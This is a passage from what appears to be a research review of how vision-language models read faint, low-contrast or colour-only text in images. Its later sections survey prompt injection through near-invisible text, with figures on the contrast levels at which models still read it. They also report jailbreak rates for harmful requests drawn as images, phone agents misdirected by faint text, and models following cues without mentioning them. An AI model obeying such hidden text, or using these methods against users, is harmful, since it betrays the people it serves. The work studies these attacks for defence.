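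Neither problem explains why most of the models did so much worse than people. A more likely reason is that the method does not separate what a model detects from how readily it says yes. Signal detection theory does this with two rates: the hit rate *H*, which is the share of yes answers when there is a pattern, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share when there is none. It combines them as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

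c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. The first number, d′, measures how well the model tells the two cases apart. The second, the criterion *c* (not to be confused with contrast), measures bias and is negative for a model that tends to say yes. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses these formulas to score models that judge whether two photographs show the same animal, because a model that always says yes would get half the answers right without looking.

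A model's bias towards answering yes or no can change its measured threshold a great deal. Suppose that in two models, the evidence for a pattern grows by one standard deviation for each 1% of contrast. One model answers yes when the evidence is at least one standard deviation above the average for a blank image, and the other when it is at least three standard deviations above. Their 50% thresholds would be 1% and 3% contrast, giving sensitivities of 100 and 33. The first would also answer yes to 16% of blank images, and the second to about 0.1%. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues had images with zero contrast, so they could have used false alarms to correct for bias, but their Weibull curve assumes no false alarms.

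Real models also differ in how readily they answer yes. In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a d′ of 0.51 on a video task, but Qwen's hit rate was 57% and Gemini's was 83%. Gemini also answered yes far more often when the right answer was no. Their criteria were 0.78 standard deviations apart, compared with two in the invented example.

Bias may also explain much of the effect of wording. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that reversing the order of the answer options moved language models' criterion by 0.78 on average but d′ by only 0.16. Those models judged text, so the result may not hold for images.

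In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models a forced choice between two patches, asking which had more contrast. They also recorded the score each model gave to each possible answer before responding, which provides information that a plain yes or no leaves out. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap between the scores grew steadily with the difference in contrast. When the contrast difference was held constant, correct answers were still more likely when the gap was larger.

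In a further experiment, a model was told to withdraw its answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withdrew 87.7% of its answers, even though 91.2% of the withdrawn answers were correct. So a VLM that says it can't tell may have received enough information to answer. However, Kumaran and colleagues did not measure the faintest contrast the models could detect, so their results can't replace the thresholds.

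### Newer models and the comparison with people

No 2026 study seems to repeat these threshold measurements on current VLMs. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) compared models' contrast ratings of clearly visible images with people's. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for an Intern model to 0.86 for a Qwen model, but the reported p-values imply that each was calculated from only about seven images.

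Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, tested 50 encoders on small colour differences. They took 500 colours around a reference colour, including 250 that people could not tell from it, and measured how much those 250 overlapped with the 250 that the encoder placed closest to the reference. The best encoder had an overlap of about 0.22, where 1 is perfect, but choosing 250 colours at random would give about 0.33 under the procedure they describe. The description is probably missing something, and until that is clear, the score is weak evidence about encoders' colour vision.

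*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to faint text. It tested text watermarks on photographs at 50 strengths, from roughly 1% to 50% opacity, to find the weakest one that each person or model noticed. Twelve people needed an average strength of 1.7, whereas GPT-4o needed 25 and the best of the 20 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, needed 20.

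The comparison between people and models favours people, because they watched for flicker as the original and altered images alternated, while the models had to compare two images and say whether there was a noticeable difference. Chen and colleagues also counted invalid or self-contradictory answers as failures to see the watermark, and several small models gave invalid answers more than 80% of the time. In tests of four models, naming the type of change in the question lowered the detection threshold by an average of 38% for blur and 68% for banding (visible steps in a smooth gradient).

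Models look less sensitive than people in these tests, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, yet some models can read text at 2% opacity. Differences between the models may explain part of this gap, since most of those in the pattern tests are small or date from 2024 and 2025. The tasks also differ, because models get a lot of practice at reading letters in training but probably very little at judging whether grey noise counts as a pattern. Letters also have familiar shapes, so a few faint strokes can be enough for a model to tell an E from an O even if it would not describe the image as having a pattern.

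None of the pattern tests required a model to read anything. Vohra and Xu tested reading with random five-character codes drawn from 22 letters and digits. A model has about a one in five million chance of guessing such a code, and a tendency to say yes can't produce a correct one. Their codes were black on white, but the same test with faint print would directly measure how much contrast a model needs to read.

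## At what contrast models can read text

Zhang and colleagues measured how often six VLMs could read faint text on an Android phone screen. They drew the phrase "This is a line of text" over the screen at five opacities, took screenshots, and tested each model 20 times per opacity. The table gives the extraction rates, the share of trials in which the model correctly reported the text.

| Model | 2% opacity | 5% opacity | 8%, 10% and 20% opacity |
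|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 at each |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 at each |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 at each |

The models failed in only four of the 600 trials, and three of those failures came from AutoGLM-Phone, a small model built to operate phone apps. No failure rate was near 50%, so the test shows only that each model's threshold for this phrase is below 2% opacity. If the text was black on white, 2% opacity means letters at grey level 250, or a Weber contrast of 4.4%. Zhang and colleagues do not report the text's colour, size or background, so the actual contrast may have differed.

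Older models could read faint text too. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked models to output only the instruction in an image, and counted only exact matches as correct. They set the text at 25% opacity, at level 5 on a black background, or at level 250 on a white one. Most models still had high success rates, especially on the plain backgrounds.

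Cheng and colleagues call such text nearly imperceptible to people, but they did not test this with human readers. The description fits some of the three versions better than others. Black text at 25% opacity on white has a Weber contrast of about 48%, so it would be easy to see except on a busy photograph. The near-white text is much fainter, with the same pixel values as black text at 2% opacity.

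### Text that differs only in colour

Zhang and colleagues also tested text that differs from its background in colour but hardly in brightness. They used YCbCr, a way of encoding colour that separates lightness from hue. In its common full-range form, it is calculated from the red, green and blue levels:

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Cb = 128 + 0.564 (B − Y)

Cr = 128 + 0.713 (R − Y)

Y approximates luminance, while Cb and Cr carry the chrominance, which is how far the colour leans towards blue and red. If Y stays fixed, raising Cb by one step raises blue by about 1.8 levels and lowers green by about 0.3. Raising Cr by one step raises red by about 1.4 levels and lowers green by about 0.7. The human eye is poor at seeing fine colour patterns, but a VLM receives the three colour channels as separate numbers, so a difference in blue is no fainter in its input than a difference in lightness.

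The table shows the smallest shift at which each model extracted anything, and its success rate at that shift. The icon columns are for a picture hidden the same way.

| Model | Text, Cb | Text, Cr | Text, both | Icon, Cb | Icon, Cr | Icon, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 3 (35%) | 2 (75%) | 1 (80%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) | 15 (100%) | 9 (100%) | 7 (100%) |
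| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 (10%) | 1 (30%) | 1 (100%) | 4 (100%) | 3 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| GLM-4V | 3 (100%) | 2 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 9 (100%) | 3 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 3 (100%) | 2 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 9 (100%) | 3 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| AutoGLM-9B | 6 (15%) | 3 (20%) | 2 (10%) | 21 (35%) | 15 (15%) | 15 (5%) |

GPT-4o could read text at the smallest shift that the format allows. AutoGLM needed a shift of 15 in Cb or 11 in Cr to read the text every time. Most models needed a larger shift for the icon than for the text. This may be because they are especially good at letters, but the icon may also have differed from the text in size and detail. The paper describes the icon as the WeChat logo in one place and as a QR code in another.

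Some of these results need checking. The rows for GLM-4V and Qwen3-VL-Plus are identical, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. The icon was on a plain white image, where all three channels are already at their maximum, so any change in colour also lowers the brightness. Lowering Cb by 15, for example, reduces blue from 255 to about 228, and green cannot rise to compensate. This lowers luminance by about 1.6%, compared with 0.9% for a one-level grey difference, so Claude may have relied partly on brightness.

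Zhang and colleagues call these shifts imperceptible, again without testing people. Once Cb was lowered by 29, AutoGLM recognised the icon every time. That shift turns white into a pale yellow with a blue level of 204, and most people would notice an icon in that colour.

The same experiment included ordinary faint text. Four models read it every time at an opacity setting of 1, and Claude did at 2. AutoGLM succeeded in only 30% of trials at a setting of 2, compared with 90% at 2% opacity in the first test, so the unit is probably 1/255 of full opacity, not 1%. If so, the four models could read black text on white when it was one brightness level darker than the background.

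Resizing may explain why Claude needed a difference of two levels. According to Vohra and Xu, Claude models before version 4.7 shrank images to at most 1,568 pixels on the long side. A full 2,280-pixel-tall screenshot from one of the test phones would shrink to 69% of its original height. A thin stroke one level darker than the background can disappear when the software averages neighbouring pixels and rounds the result.

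### How far to trust these rates

A score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true reading rate of about 85%, since a model that reads the phrase 85% of the time would still get a perfect score in about 4% of such tests (0.85^20 ≈ 0.039). For AutoGLM's 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is 68% to 99%, so the test doesn't establish that AutoGLM is worse than GPT-4o at 2% opacity. This uncertainty hardly matters for security, because text that a model reads 85% of the time is already dangerous.

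All the trials used the same phrase, which is a bigger problem. When Vohra and Xu sent models some images twice, the second reading matched the first in 84% to 100% of cases. Twenty readings of one phrase are therefore much weaker evidence than one reading each of 20 phrases.

The phrase "This is a line of text" is also easy to guess from a few letters. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid words in the light and dark areas of generated scenes and measured how much familiarity helped models read them. Replacing each word with an anagram cut accuracy by 23 to 35 percentage points, depending on how they processed the image. Rearranging the letters also changes the word's shape, so guessing may not account for the whole drop. But a model could plausibly score well on the familiar phrase and much worse on a faint password or account number.

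Letter size and background probably also matter. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had four open models read single words at different contrasts and font sizes. Accuracy rose steeply over a narrow range of contrast, and where that range fell depended on the model and the font size. A single extraction rate measured at 2% opacity therefore can't be applied to all text at that opacity.

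Ide and colleagues come closest to measuring a threshold curve, but they did not test people, and the models they tested were old by 2026. They gave half a point for partly correct answers, so their curves only approximate the share of words read correctly. They measured contrast as ΔE, the distance between two colours in a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally different to people.

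No published study seems to have measured how reading accuracy changes with contrast for the models of late 2026. Vohra and Xu tested recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but only with black print. These models probably read faint text at least as well as GPT-4o, but image resizing and training data can change between versions, so this needs testing.

### An experiment with people and models

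Vohra and Xu's test would need few changes to measure contrast thresholds for both people and models. A thick red ring already marks each random code, so the reader doesn't have to search for it. The new version would print the codes at ten differences from the background, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 levels. With four letter sizes, three backgrounds and 20 codes for each combination, it would need 2,400 images.

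People and models would read the same image files. The researchers would measure the monitor's light output and fix the viewing distance, so they could convert levels to contrast and pixels to degrees of visual angle. In another session, people could zoom in and raise the brightness, as a suspicious user might. Leaving out the red ring in some images would show how often people notice text when they don't know where it is.

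For each reader, letter size and background, the researchers could fit this curve to the share of codes read correctly:

P(c) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + (α / c)^β)

Here, *c* is the contrast, and α is the contrast at which performance is halfway between its lowest and highest levels. β sets how steep the curve is, and γ is the success rate from guessing, which is almost zero for these codes. λ is the share of codes that the reader gets wrong even when they are perfectly clear. It is needed because, in Vohra and Xu's results, two OpenAI models misread some large, black codes, and a simple S-shaped curve did not fit in three cases.

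The gap between people and a model is the ratio of their α values. If α were 4% for people and 1% for the model at some letter size, the model could read most text at 2% contrast, while people could read very little of it. The study could also measure detection separately from reading by showing people and models a blank image and an image with a code, then asking which one contains the code. This would avoid the bias of yes-or-no questions.

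The experiment might find no contrast threshold for the best models when the letters are large. In an ordinary 8-bit image, the faintest text a single flat grey can produce on white is one level darker than the background. If GPT-4o can already read that, its threshold might appear only for small letters or on busy backgrounds.

### Why pattern tests gave such different results

Differences between models can't fully explain why models seemed so insensitive in the pattern tests, because GPT-4o was used in both kinds of test. It needed a much stronger watermark than people did to report a difference between two photographs, yet it read Zhang's phrase at 2% opacity in all 20 trials. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o between the tests, and the photographs probably made the watermark harder to detect than text on a phone screen. The watermark test also didn't require GPT-4o to identify the text.

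Studies have tested models in at least three ways: asking whether there is a pattern, measuring the distance between an encoder's features, and asking for the text. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that different methods can give very different results for the same model.

Researchers studied text hidden in the large light and dark shapes of a picture, which people can read by squinting. They generated 500 pairs of scenes, with hidden text in only one scene of each pair, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart using features from Qwen3.5-9B's vision encoder. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with text above a random one without, was between 0.96 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that had to identify the hidden character did much worse, with an AUC of at most 0.72 for Chinese characters and 0.61 for Latin letters.

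The full model often failed to transcribe text that its encoder could apparently detect. When Peng and colleagues asked it to transcribe 256 images containing text, it returned an empty answer for 123. A model's failure to transcribe text is therefore poor evidence that its encoder did not detect it.

Peng and colleagues also found that averaging features over the wrong area hides information about characters. When they averaged only the patches on a character's strokes, the classifier identified characters with an AUC of 0.774. The AUC fell to 0.649 when they shifted the same arrangement of patches away from the strokes. A distance calculated from all of an encoder's features may similarly understate how much information those features contain about a small, faint word.

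These experiments mostly concern one model, and they used hidden shapes rather than faint letters. They show that readouts can disagree, but they don't explain why models read faint words so well and judge faint patterns so badly. They also found the reverse, with the presence of text easier to extract than its identity. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), a study of a related gap, found that models need fewer pixels to recognise text than to use it in an answer.

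One likely reason models can read such faint text is that a screenshot contains no random noise. Suppose a stroke covers *n* pixels and is Δ levels darker than the background, and each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ levels. An ideal observer who knows where the stroke would be can detect it with a sensitivity of

d′ = (Δ / σ) × √n

If a stroke is 5 levels darker than its background and the noise is 10 levels, d′ is 5 for a stroke of 100 pixels, which is easy to detect. For a stroke of 9 pixels, d′ is only 1.5. As the noise approaches zero, d′ grows without limit, so in principle even a difference of one level is enough to detect the stroke. This doesn't apply to people, because their eyes add noise to everything they see.

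This part of the explanation is still conjecture. The formula describes what an ideal observer could do, not what a VLM has learned to do. A lack of noise also does not explain why models judge patterns so badly. Researchers could test the explanation directly by adding noise to faint text and checking whether the models' thresholds rise as the formula predicts.

Models may read faint letters well because they were trained on so much text, but this is also conjecture. Zhang's icon results fit this idea but do not rule out other explanations. A better test would compare real letters with invented symbols that have the same strokes, size and contrast.

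### Text that people can read and models can't

Models also miss text that people read easily. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* with DecoyBench, a set of 300 images that each contain two texts in the same place, one formed by thin, sharp outlines and the other by soft shading. Ten people read the images, two per image. The researchers tested six models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Claude families, first with a plain request to transcribe everything and then with instructions that described both layers.

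| Image size and text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 512 pixels, sharp outlines | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512 pixels, soft shading | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 pixels, sharp outlines | 0% | 0% |
| 64 pixels, soft shading | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

In the large images, the models could read the outlines but almost never the shading, even when the instructions told them to look for it. With these instructions, the Gemini models usually gave a second text, but it was almost always wrong. Shrinking the images removed the thin outlines, and the models could then read the shading about as well as people. So they can recognise letters made of soft shading, but sharp lines in the same place interfere. The study used a single font style and did not test the shading without the outlines at full size, which would have isolated the interference better.

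Sharp edges may partly explain why models can read faint text. Ordinary letters at 2% opacity have very low contrast, but their edges are still sharp and nothing on a plain background competes with them. In DecoyBench, the shading competes with outlines that carry a different message. A model can therefore be better than people at reading one kind of text and much worse at another, so a single number for its sensitivity would be misleading.

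Models also struggle to read text that people have hidden in images outside the laboratory. Peng and colleagues collected 1,076 such images, mostly profile photos, from a content moderation system. The hidden text included web addresses, contact details and slogans. The researchers scored transcriptions by how closely the characters matched the correct text, with 100 for a perfect match. Six people averaged 98.6, compared with 24.4 for Qwen3-VL-235B, 22.3 for Claude Opus 5, 18.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.3 for GPT-6 Astra. The images came from cases where automated review had failed, so the scores do not show how often models miss text in ordinary images.

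Contrast doesn't seem to be the main problem in these images. Strengthening local contrast changed Qwen3.5-9B's score from 26.4 to 25.9, while blurring the images raised it to 39.3.

Models also struggle when letters are cut up or overlap. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut up the characters in 100 four-character Chinese idioms and joined pieces of different characters. They also split 100 eight-letter English words into halves, coloured one half red and the other green, and overlaid them. They report that ten people read everything correctly. The models got at most about 5% of the idioms completely right, and the best result on the English words was about 20%, by GPT-5 with a prompt that explained the task. The human score of 100% seems a little too good, and the paper elsewhere calls it near-perfect, but the gap would be large even if people had scored much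 lower.

Earlier tests of hidden pictures need more cautious interpretation. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) introduced HC-Bench, a set of 112 generated scenes, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects. When asked directly what was hidden, none of the 11 models tested got more than 5.4% right in either half. After the researchers shrank the images to 32–128 pixels, accuracy rose to 91–100%.

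Li, Cai and Wang give no measured human score for HC-Bench, and its hidden text is hard for people to read too. Two readers in Peng's study recovered an average of only 35.7% of it, even though they were allowed to squint. HC-Bench is therefore good evidence that models miss such text, but not that people can easily read it.

Shrinking the images also worked much less well in later studies. In *Now You See the Hate* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen2-VL-2B on HC-Bench from 17.0% to 2.7%. Accuracy reached 98.2% when the researchers asked about seven differently processed versions of each image. The four general-purpose models in Peng's comparison read between 9% and 34% of HC-Bench's text after shrinking. The original protocol may have inflated its results, because the researchers could ask a follow-up question that named the correct answer when a model failed.

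The strength of the hidden pattern matters too. Liu and colleagues made 6,000 images at three strengths and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them. The model read 2.6% of the words in the original images and 53.6% after the images were shrunk. In the shrunken images, it read 9.1% of the words in the weakest patterns and 82.9% in the strongest. The study did not test people, so it doesn't show how many of the words in the weakest patterns they could have read.

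Training can remove much of this weakness. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the original images by having it imitate a copy of itself that also received a shrunken image and the correct text. Its score on the original images rose from 26.5 to 88.6, but its score on DocVQA, a test of questions about documents, fell from 95.9 to 93.0. Training only the vision encoder raised the score on the original images to 71.1, compared with 29.3 when only the language model was trained. The original pixels therefore contained enough information to read most of the text, and the untrained model failed mainly because of how its encoder processed them.

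## When faint text changes what a model does

A model that can read faint text does not necessarily act on it. Suppose a user uploads a scanned form and asks when a payment is due. The form says 2 May in ordinary print, but a faint line at the bottom says that the date has moved to 9 May and that all replies must be in French. The line can affect the model at four steps:

| Step | In the example | How to test it |
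|---|---|---|
| Encode | The visual tokens depend on what the line says | Train a classifier on the tokens |
| Report | The model copies out the line when asked for all the text | Measure the extraction rate |
| Use | The model gives 9 May as the due date | Compare answers with and without the line |
| Obey | The model replies in French | Measure the attack success rate |

A model can't report, use or obey text that never reaches its visual tokens. When text does reach them, the model may do one of these things without another. It might answer 9 May without being able to copy out the line, or copy the line perfectly and still answer 2 May. A model uses text when it treats it as information and obeys it when it treats it as a command. The user here probably wants the correct date but not the French.

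### Reading text and using it

*VLMs Read Aloud* measured how often models fail to use text that they can transcribe. The study took 300 questions about long documents and kept only the passages needed to answer each one. It rendered these passages as images with characters about 6 pixels tall, then enlarged those images until the characters were 9, 15 and 24 pixels tall. Enlarging adds no detail, but it usually gives the model more visual tokens per character.

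Each model answered every question from the original text, from the image, and from its own transcript of the image. The researchers counted the text as recognised if the right answer appeared word for word in a second, separate transcript. For the recognised questions, they calculated

gap = accuracy from the transcript − accuracy from the image

At 15 pixels, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the text for 84% of the questions. It answered 66.4% of those questions correctly from its transcript and 55.7% from the image, a gap of 10.7 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 16.6). Most of its wrong answers from the image were other names or numbers from the same passage rather than misread words.

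The model needed larger letters to answer questions from text in an image than to read that text. Among questions it could answer from the original text, recognition rose from 49% at 9 pixels to 86% at 15 pixels and then levelled off. Its accuracy when answering from the image was 64% at 15 pixels and reached 81% only at 24 pixels. Bigger models read better but had the same trouble using what they read. Between the 2-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, recognition at 15 pixels rose from 62% to 88%, while the gap between recognition and accuracy stayed between 11 and 14 points.

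The failures came after the model had encoded the image. The researchers translated the model's internal state at each visual token into the words it most resembled. The words of the right answer appeared among them just as often when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly.

Reasoning before answering closed much of the gap. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had no gap when it reasoned, but an 11.2-point gap when the researchers made it answer immediately. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the gap was 6.0 points with reasoning and 13.1 without. Almost nine in ten of these models' reasoning texts shared at least six consecutive words with their transcripts. When the researchers edited the reasoning, versions that still stated the answer kept 58% to 97% of the benefit, while versions without the answer kept essentially none. The benefit seems to come from putting the answer into words.

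Two of the newest models did better. On a subset of 90 questions, GPT-6.1 had a gap of 3.6 points and Gemini 4 had none, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest gap for either.

These findings concern small text in full contrast. Faint text may have a similar range, in which a model can transcribe the words but often fails to use them, though no published study seems to have looked for one. If the range exists, extraction rates like those of Zhang and colleagues overstate how often faint text changes ordinary answers. The questions in *VLMs Read Aloud* also asked for something in the text, whereas a user who hasn't noticed a faint line will usually be asking about something else. Cheng and colleagues show examples of near-invisible text changing the pictures a model generates from an image, but these don't show how often that happens.

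### Influence without mention

Text influences a model subliminally if it changes the model's answer and the model does not mention the text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a different effect, subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through seemingly meaningless training data such as number sequences.

No one seems to have measured the subliminal influence of faint text. The closest study, *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026), used clearly visible cues. The researchers asked models about the colours of polygons. Without changing the polygons, they added marks on the image, a written hint, or both, all favouring the same wrong answer. They checked whether the model chose that answer and whether its explanation mentioned the cue.

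Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the marks on 44 of 50 polygon questions that it had answered correctly without them. In 40 of those 44 cases, it never mentioned the marks and explained the wrong colour as if it had seen it. When the researchers added the written hint, the model got 49 questions wrong, but only six of those explanations mentioned neither cue. Most mentioned the hint and only eight mentioned the marks, so an explanation that acknowledges one influence can still omit another.

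Newer models also followed cues without mentioning them, though at very different rates. With both cues present, GPT-6 Luna gave the suggested wrong answer on 12 of 34 polygon questions and mentioned neither cue in six of those answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave it on 15 of 36 and mentioned neither cue in two, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave it on 20 of 42 and always mentioned a cue. On another task, about art styles and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions and never mentioned them. These samples are small, and each includes only questions that the model got right without cues, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

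Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that models rarely mention subtle biases in an image compared with explicit ones in text. Faint text is both subtle and textual, so models might mention its influence or leave it out. Reading a model's reasoning may not show whether faint text changed its answer. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason are more likely to refer to misleading text, but their long, fluent explanations can still appear to rest on the image when the answer came from the text.

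A model that doesn't mention the faint text may still be able to report it if asked. A stricter definition of subliminal, closer to the one for people, would require that the model can't transcribe the text even on request. Researchers could test this by writing a wrong answer faintly in an image at several contrasts, comparing the model's choices with and without it, and asking the model in separate sessions to transcribe the image. Any effect at contrasts where transcription fails would be subliminal in the strict sense. The test would need small letters or a busy background, because the strongest models may be able to read even the faintest large letters on a plain one.

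### How often models obey text of different visibility

Demonstrations like Brave's show that a product can follow instructions in faint text, but they rarely include success rates. On July 1, 2026, DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products, announced a similar vulnerability called InkJect and named GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. In its press release, the company says success varied between models but gives no success rates, contrast levels or tests with human viewers. It also says models can read white text on white backgrounds, which is impossible from an image if the two whites are identical.

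Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, give actual rates. They drew 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. A trial counted as a success if the response contained anything useful for the harmful purpose. The researchers repeated the test with half the contrast, with heavy blur and with smaller letters. They also measured the undegraded 20-pixel text twice, once for the contrast and blur tests and once for the size test:

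| Model | Undegraded (two runs) | Half contrast | Heavy blur | 6-pixel font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0%, 7.7% | 7.6% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0%, 16.4% | 14.9% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.5%, 73.8% | 75.4% | 26.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.4%, 48.2% | 41.7% | 25.2% | 23.9% |

Halving the contrast made almost no difference. Compared with the first undegraded run, success rose by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Mistral, and fell by 3.1 for Claude and 1.7 for Qwen. These changes are mostly within run-to-run variation, since the two undegraded runs differ by 0.7 to 4.8 points. Black text on white is still easy to read at half contrast, so the result is unsurprising and is not evidence about text near the limit of human vision.

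Heavy blur and tiny letters cut success sharply, probably because the models could no longer read much of the text. Increasing the font size beyond about 10 or 12 pixels made little difference.

Models often refused requests even when the text was perfectly legible. When Balakrishnan and colleagues typed the same requests instead of drawing them, GPT-4o complied with 35.6% and Claude with 46.6%, compared with at most 7.7% and 21.6% for images. Qwen complied about equally often with both formats. The user's prompt told the models to follow the image, so these rates measure refusal of harmful requests more than the confusion between content and instructions that prompt injection depends on.

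Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, tested much fainter text, and their prompts did not tell the models to follow it. They took two VLMs trained to tell photographs from AI-generated pictures, chose 200 images that both classified correctly, and overlaid misleading text or logos. The share of verdicts that flipped rose with opacity:

| Opacity | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
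|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 12.5% | 24.4% | 30.4% | 33.4% | 34.1% | 34.3% |

More than four-fifths of the increase came between 5% and 40% opacity. At 5%, the overlay had over a third of its full effect, but the models may not have read it in every successful trial. In the main experiment, random words at 95% opacity flipped 21% to 25% of correct verdicts on AI-generated pictures in one of the two datasets, so simply having an overlay probably causes some flips. Lee and colleagues did not include random words in the opacity test.

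*Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) reported a similar trade-off for instructions on photographs. GPT-4-turbo followed conspicuous text in 73% to 100% of trials, depending on the wording. It followed the most closely blended text in at most 10% of trials, and often failed to detect it. With a less closely blended version, success reached 64% when the text was 20 levels brighter than the average of its background, 52% at 15 levels and 18% at zero. Text that matches the average brightness of its background can still be legible in places, because the background of a photograph varies.

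Changing only the wording raised success from 41% to 64% at the same 20 levels. This helps separate reading from obeying:

share obeyed = share read × share obeyed once read

If the model obeyed the better wording 64% of the time, it must have read at least 64% of those texts. It obeyed the other wording 41% of the time, so if both were equally legible, it obeyed at most 41/64, or about 64%, of the texts it read with that wording. Contrast and size should mainly affect whether a model reads the text, and its training should mainly affect whether it obeys text it has read. That would explain why success levels off once text is easy to read. But contrast may also affect whether a model obeys text it has read, for example if it gives less weight to faint text, and none of these studies measured reading and obeying on the same images across a range of contrasts.

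Nagaraja and colleagues call their blended text nearly invisible but did not test whether people could see it. They also sent each image without a question, so the model had no user request to follow instead of the text. The rates may therefore be higher than in normal use.

### Model size

Models seem to have become able to read text in images before they became able to follow it as an instruction. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, put clearly visible instructions on a picture of a tiger and asked models what the picture showed. Every model could report the text when asked. Only the larger ones, including the 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, followed a simple instruction, and only the GPT-4 models followed a harder one. This was a pass-or-fail test on a single picture, so it gives only a rough idea of the pattern.

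Zhu then measured how often the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA followed fainter text. The model had to pick the right breed for 500 pet photographs, and it got 91% right without any text. The added text suggested a wrong breed. When the text changed each colour channel by at most 8 levels, the model chose the suggested breed 26.6% of the time. The rate was 48.6% at 16 levels and 69.4% at 32. Each rate is the highest among five font sizes, so it somewhat overstates the success an attacker could expect.

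Lee and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be easier to mislead. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The smallest was the least affected in most comparisons, but the difference between the two larger models was inconsistent. Size doesn't settle the matter across model families either. In Balakrishnan's tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL complied far more often than GPT-4o. By 2026, small models could follow instructions in images, and differences in safety training probably mattered more than size for harmful requests.

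### Agents that operate phones

Li and colleagues report the largest misdirection rates. They tested AI agents that operate phone apps on the faint text from their study of 195 people. An agent counted as misdirected if it chose a decoy button instead of doing the user's task. Across 546 tasks in 13 apps, the average rate was 77.4% in static tests, which measured only the agent's first action, and 67.2% in running apps, where the agent could take up to five actions.

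Those averages are not rates for faint text. Three of the five agents, DroidBot-GPT, AutoDroid and T3A, read a textual description of the screen and never receive pixels. A fourth, M3A, receives both text and a screenshot. Only AppAgent relies on the screenshot alone, and its results were:

| Tasks | Qwen3.5-Flash, static | Qwen3.5-Flash, running | GPT-4o, static | GPT-4o, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
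| Original | 76.3% | 84.2% | 69.2% | 80.8% |
| Reworded | 67.7% | 56.2% | 66.4% | 61.0% |
| New tasks within the app | 71.0% | 59.7% | 74.0% | 58.9% |
| Tasks the app can't do | 89.2% | 70.8% | 80.8% | 64.6% |

The unweighted averages are about 74% in static tests and 67% in running apps, so leaving out the agents that read text hardly changes the main figures. Li and colleagues left out AppAgent running on a smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, because it completed only 4.2% of tasks even without interference.

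A harder problem is that the visual condition combined the faint text with an ordinary, clearly drawn decoy button, and Li and colleagues report no test with the button alone. An agent may sometimes press a prominent extra button without reading anything, particularly when the app can't do what the user asked. Moving the button sideways lowered static rates by up to about 15 points, so the button itself probably matters.

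The faint text had some effect. The text came in two parts, and keeping only the more effective part reduced AppAgent's misdirection rate with Qwen3.5-Flash from 62.1% to 50.9%. It is unknown how much of the remaining 50.9% came from the text. The study had no version with the same words in clear black print, so it doesn't show how much making the text faint weakens the attack.

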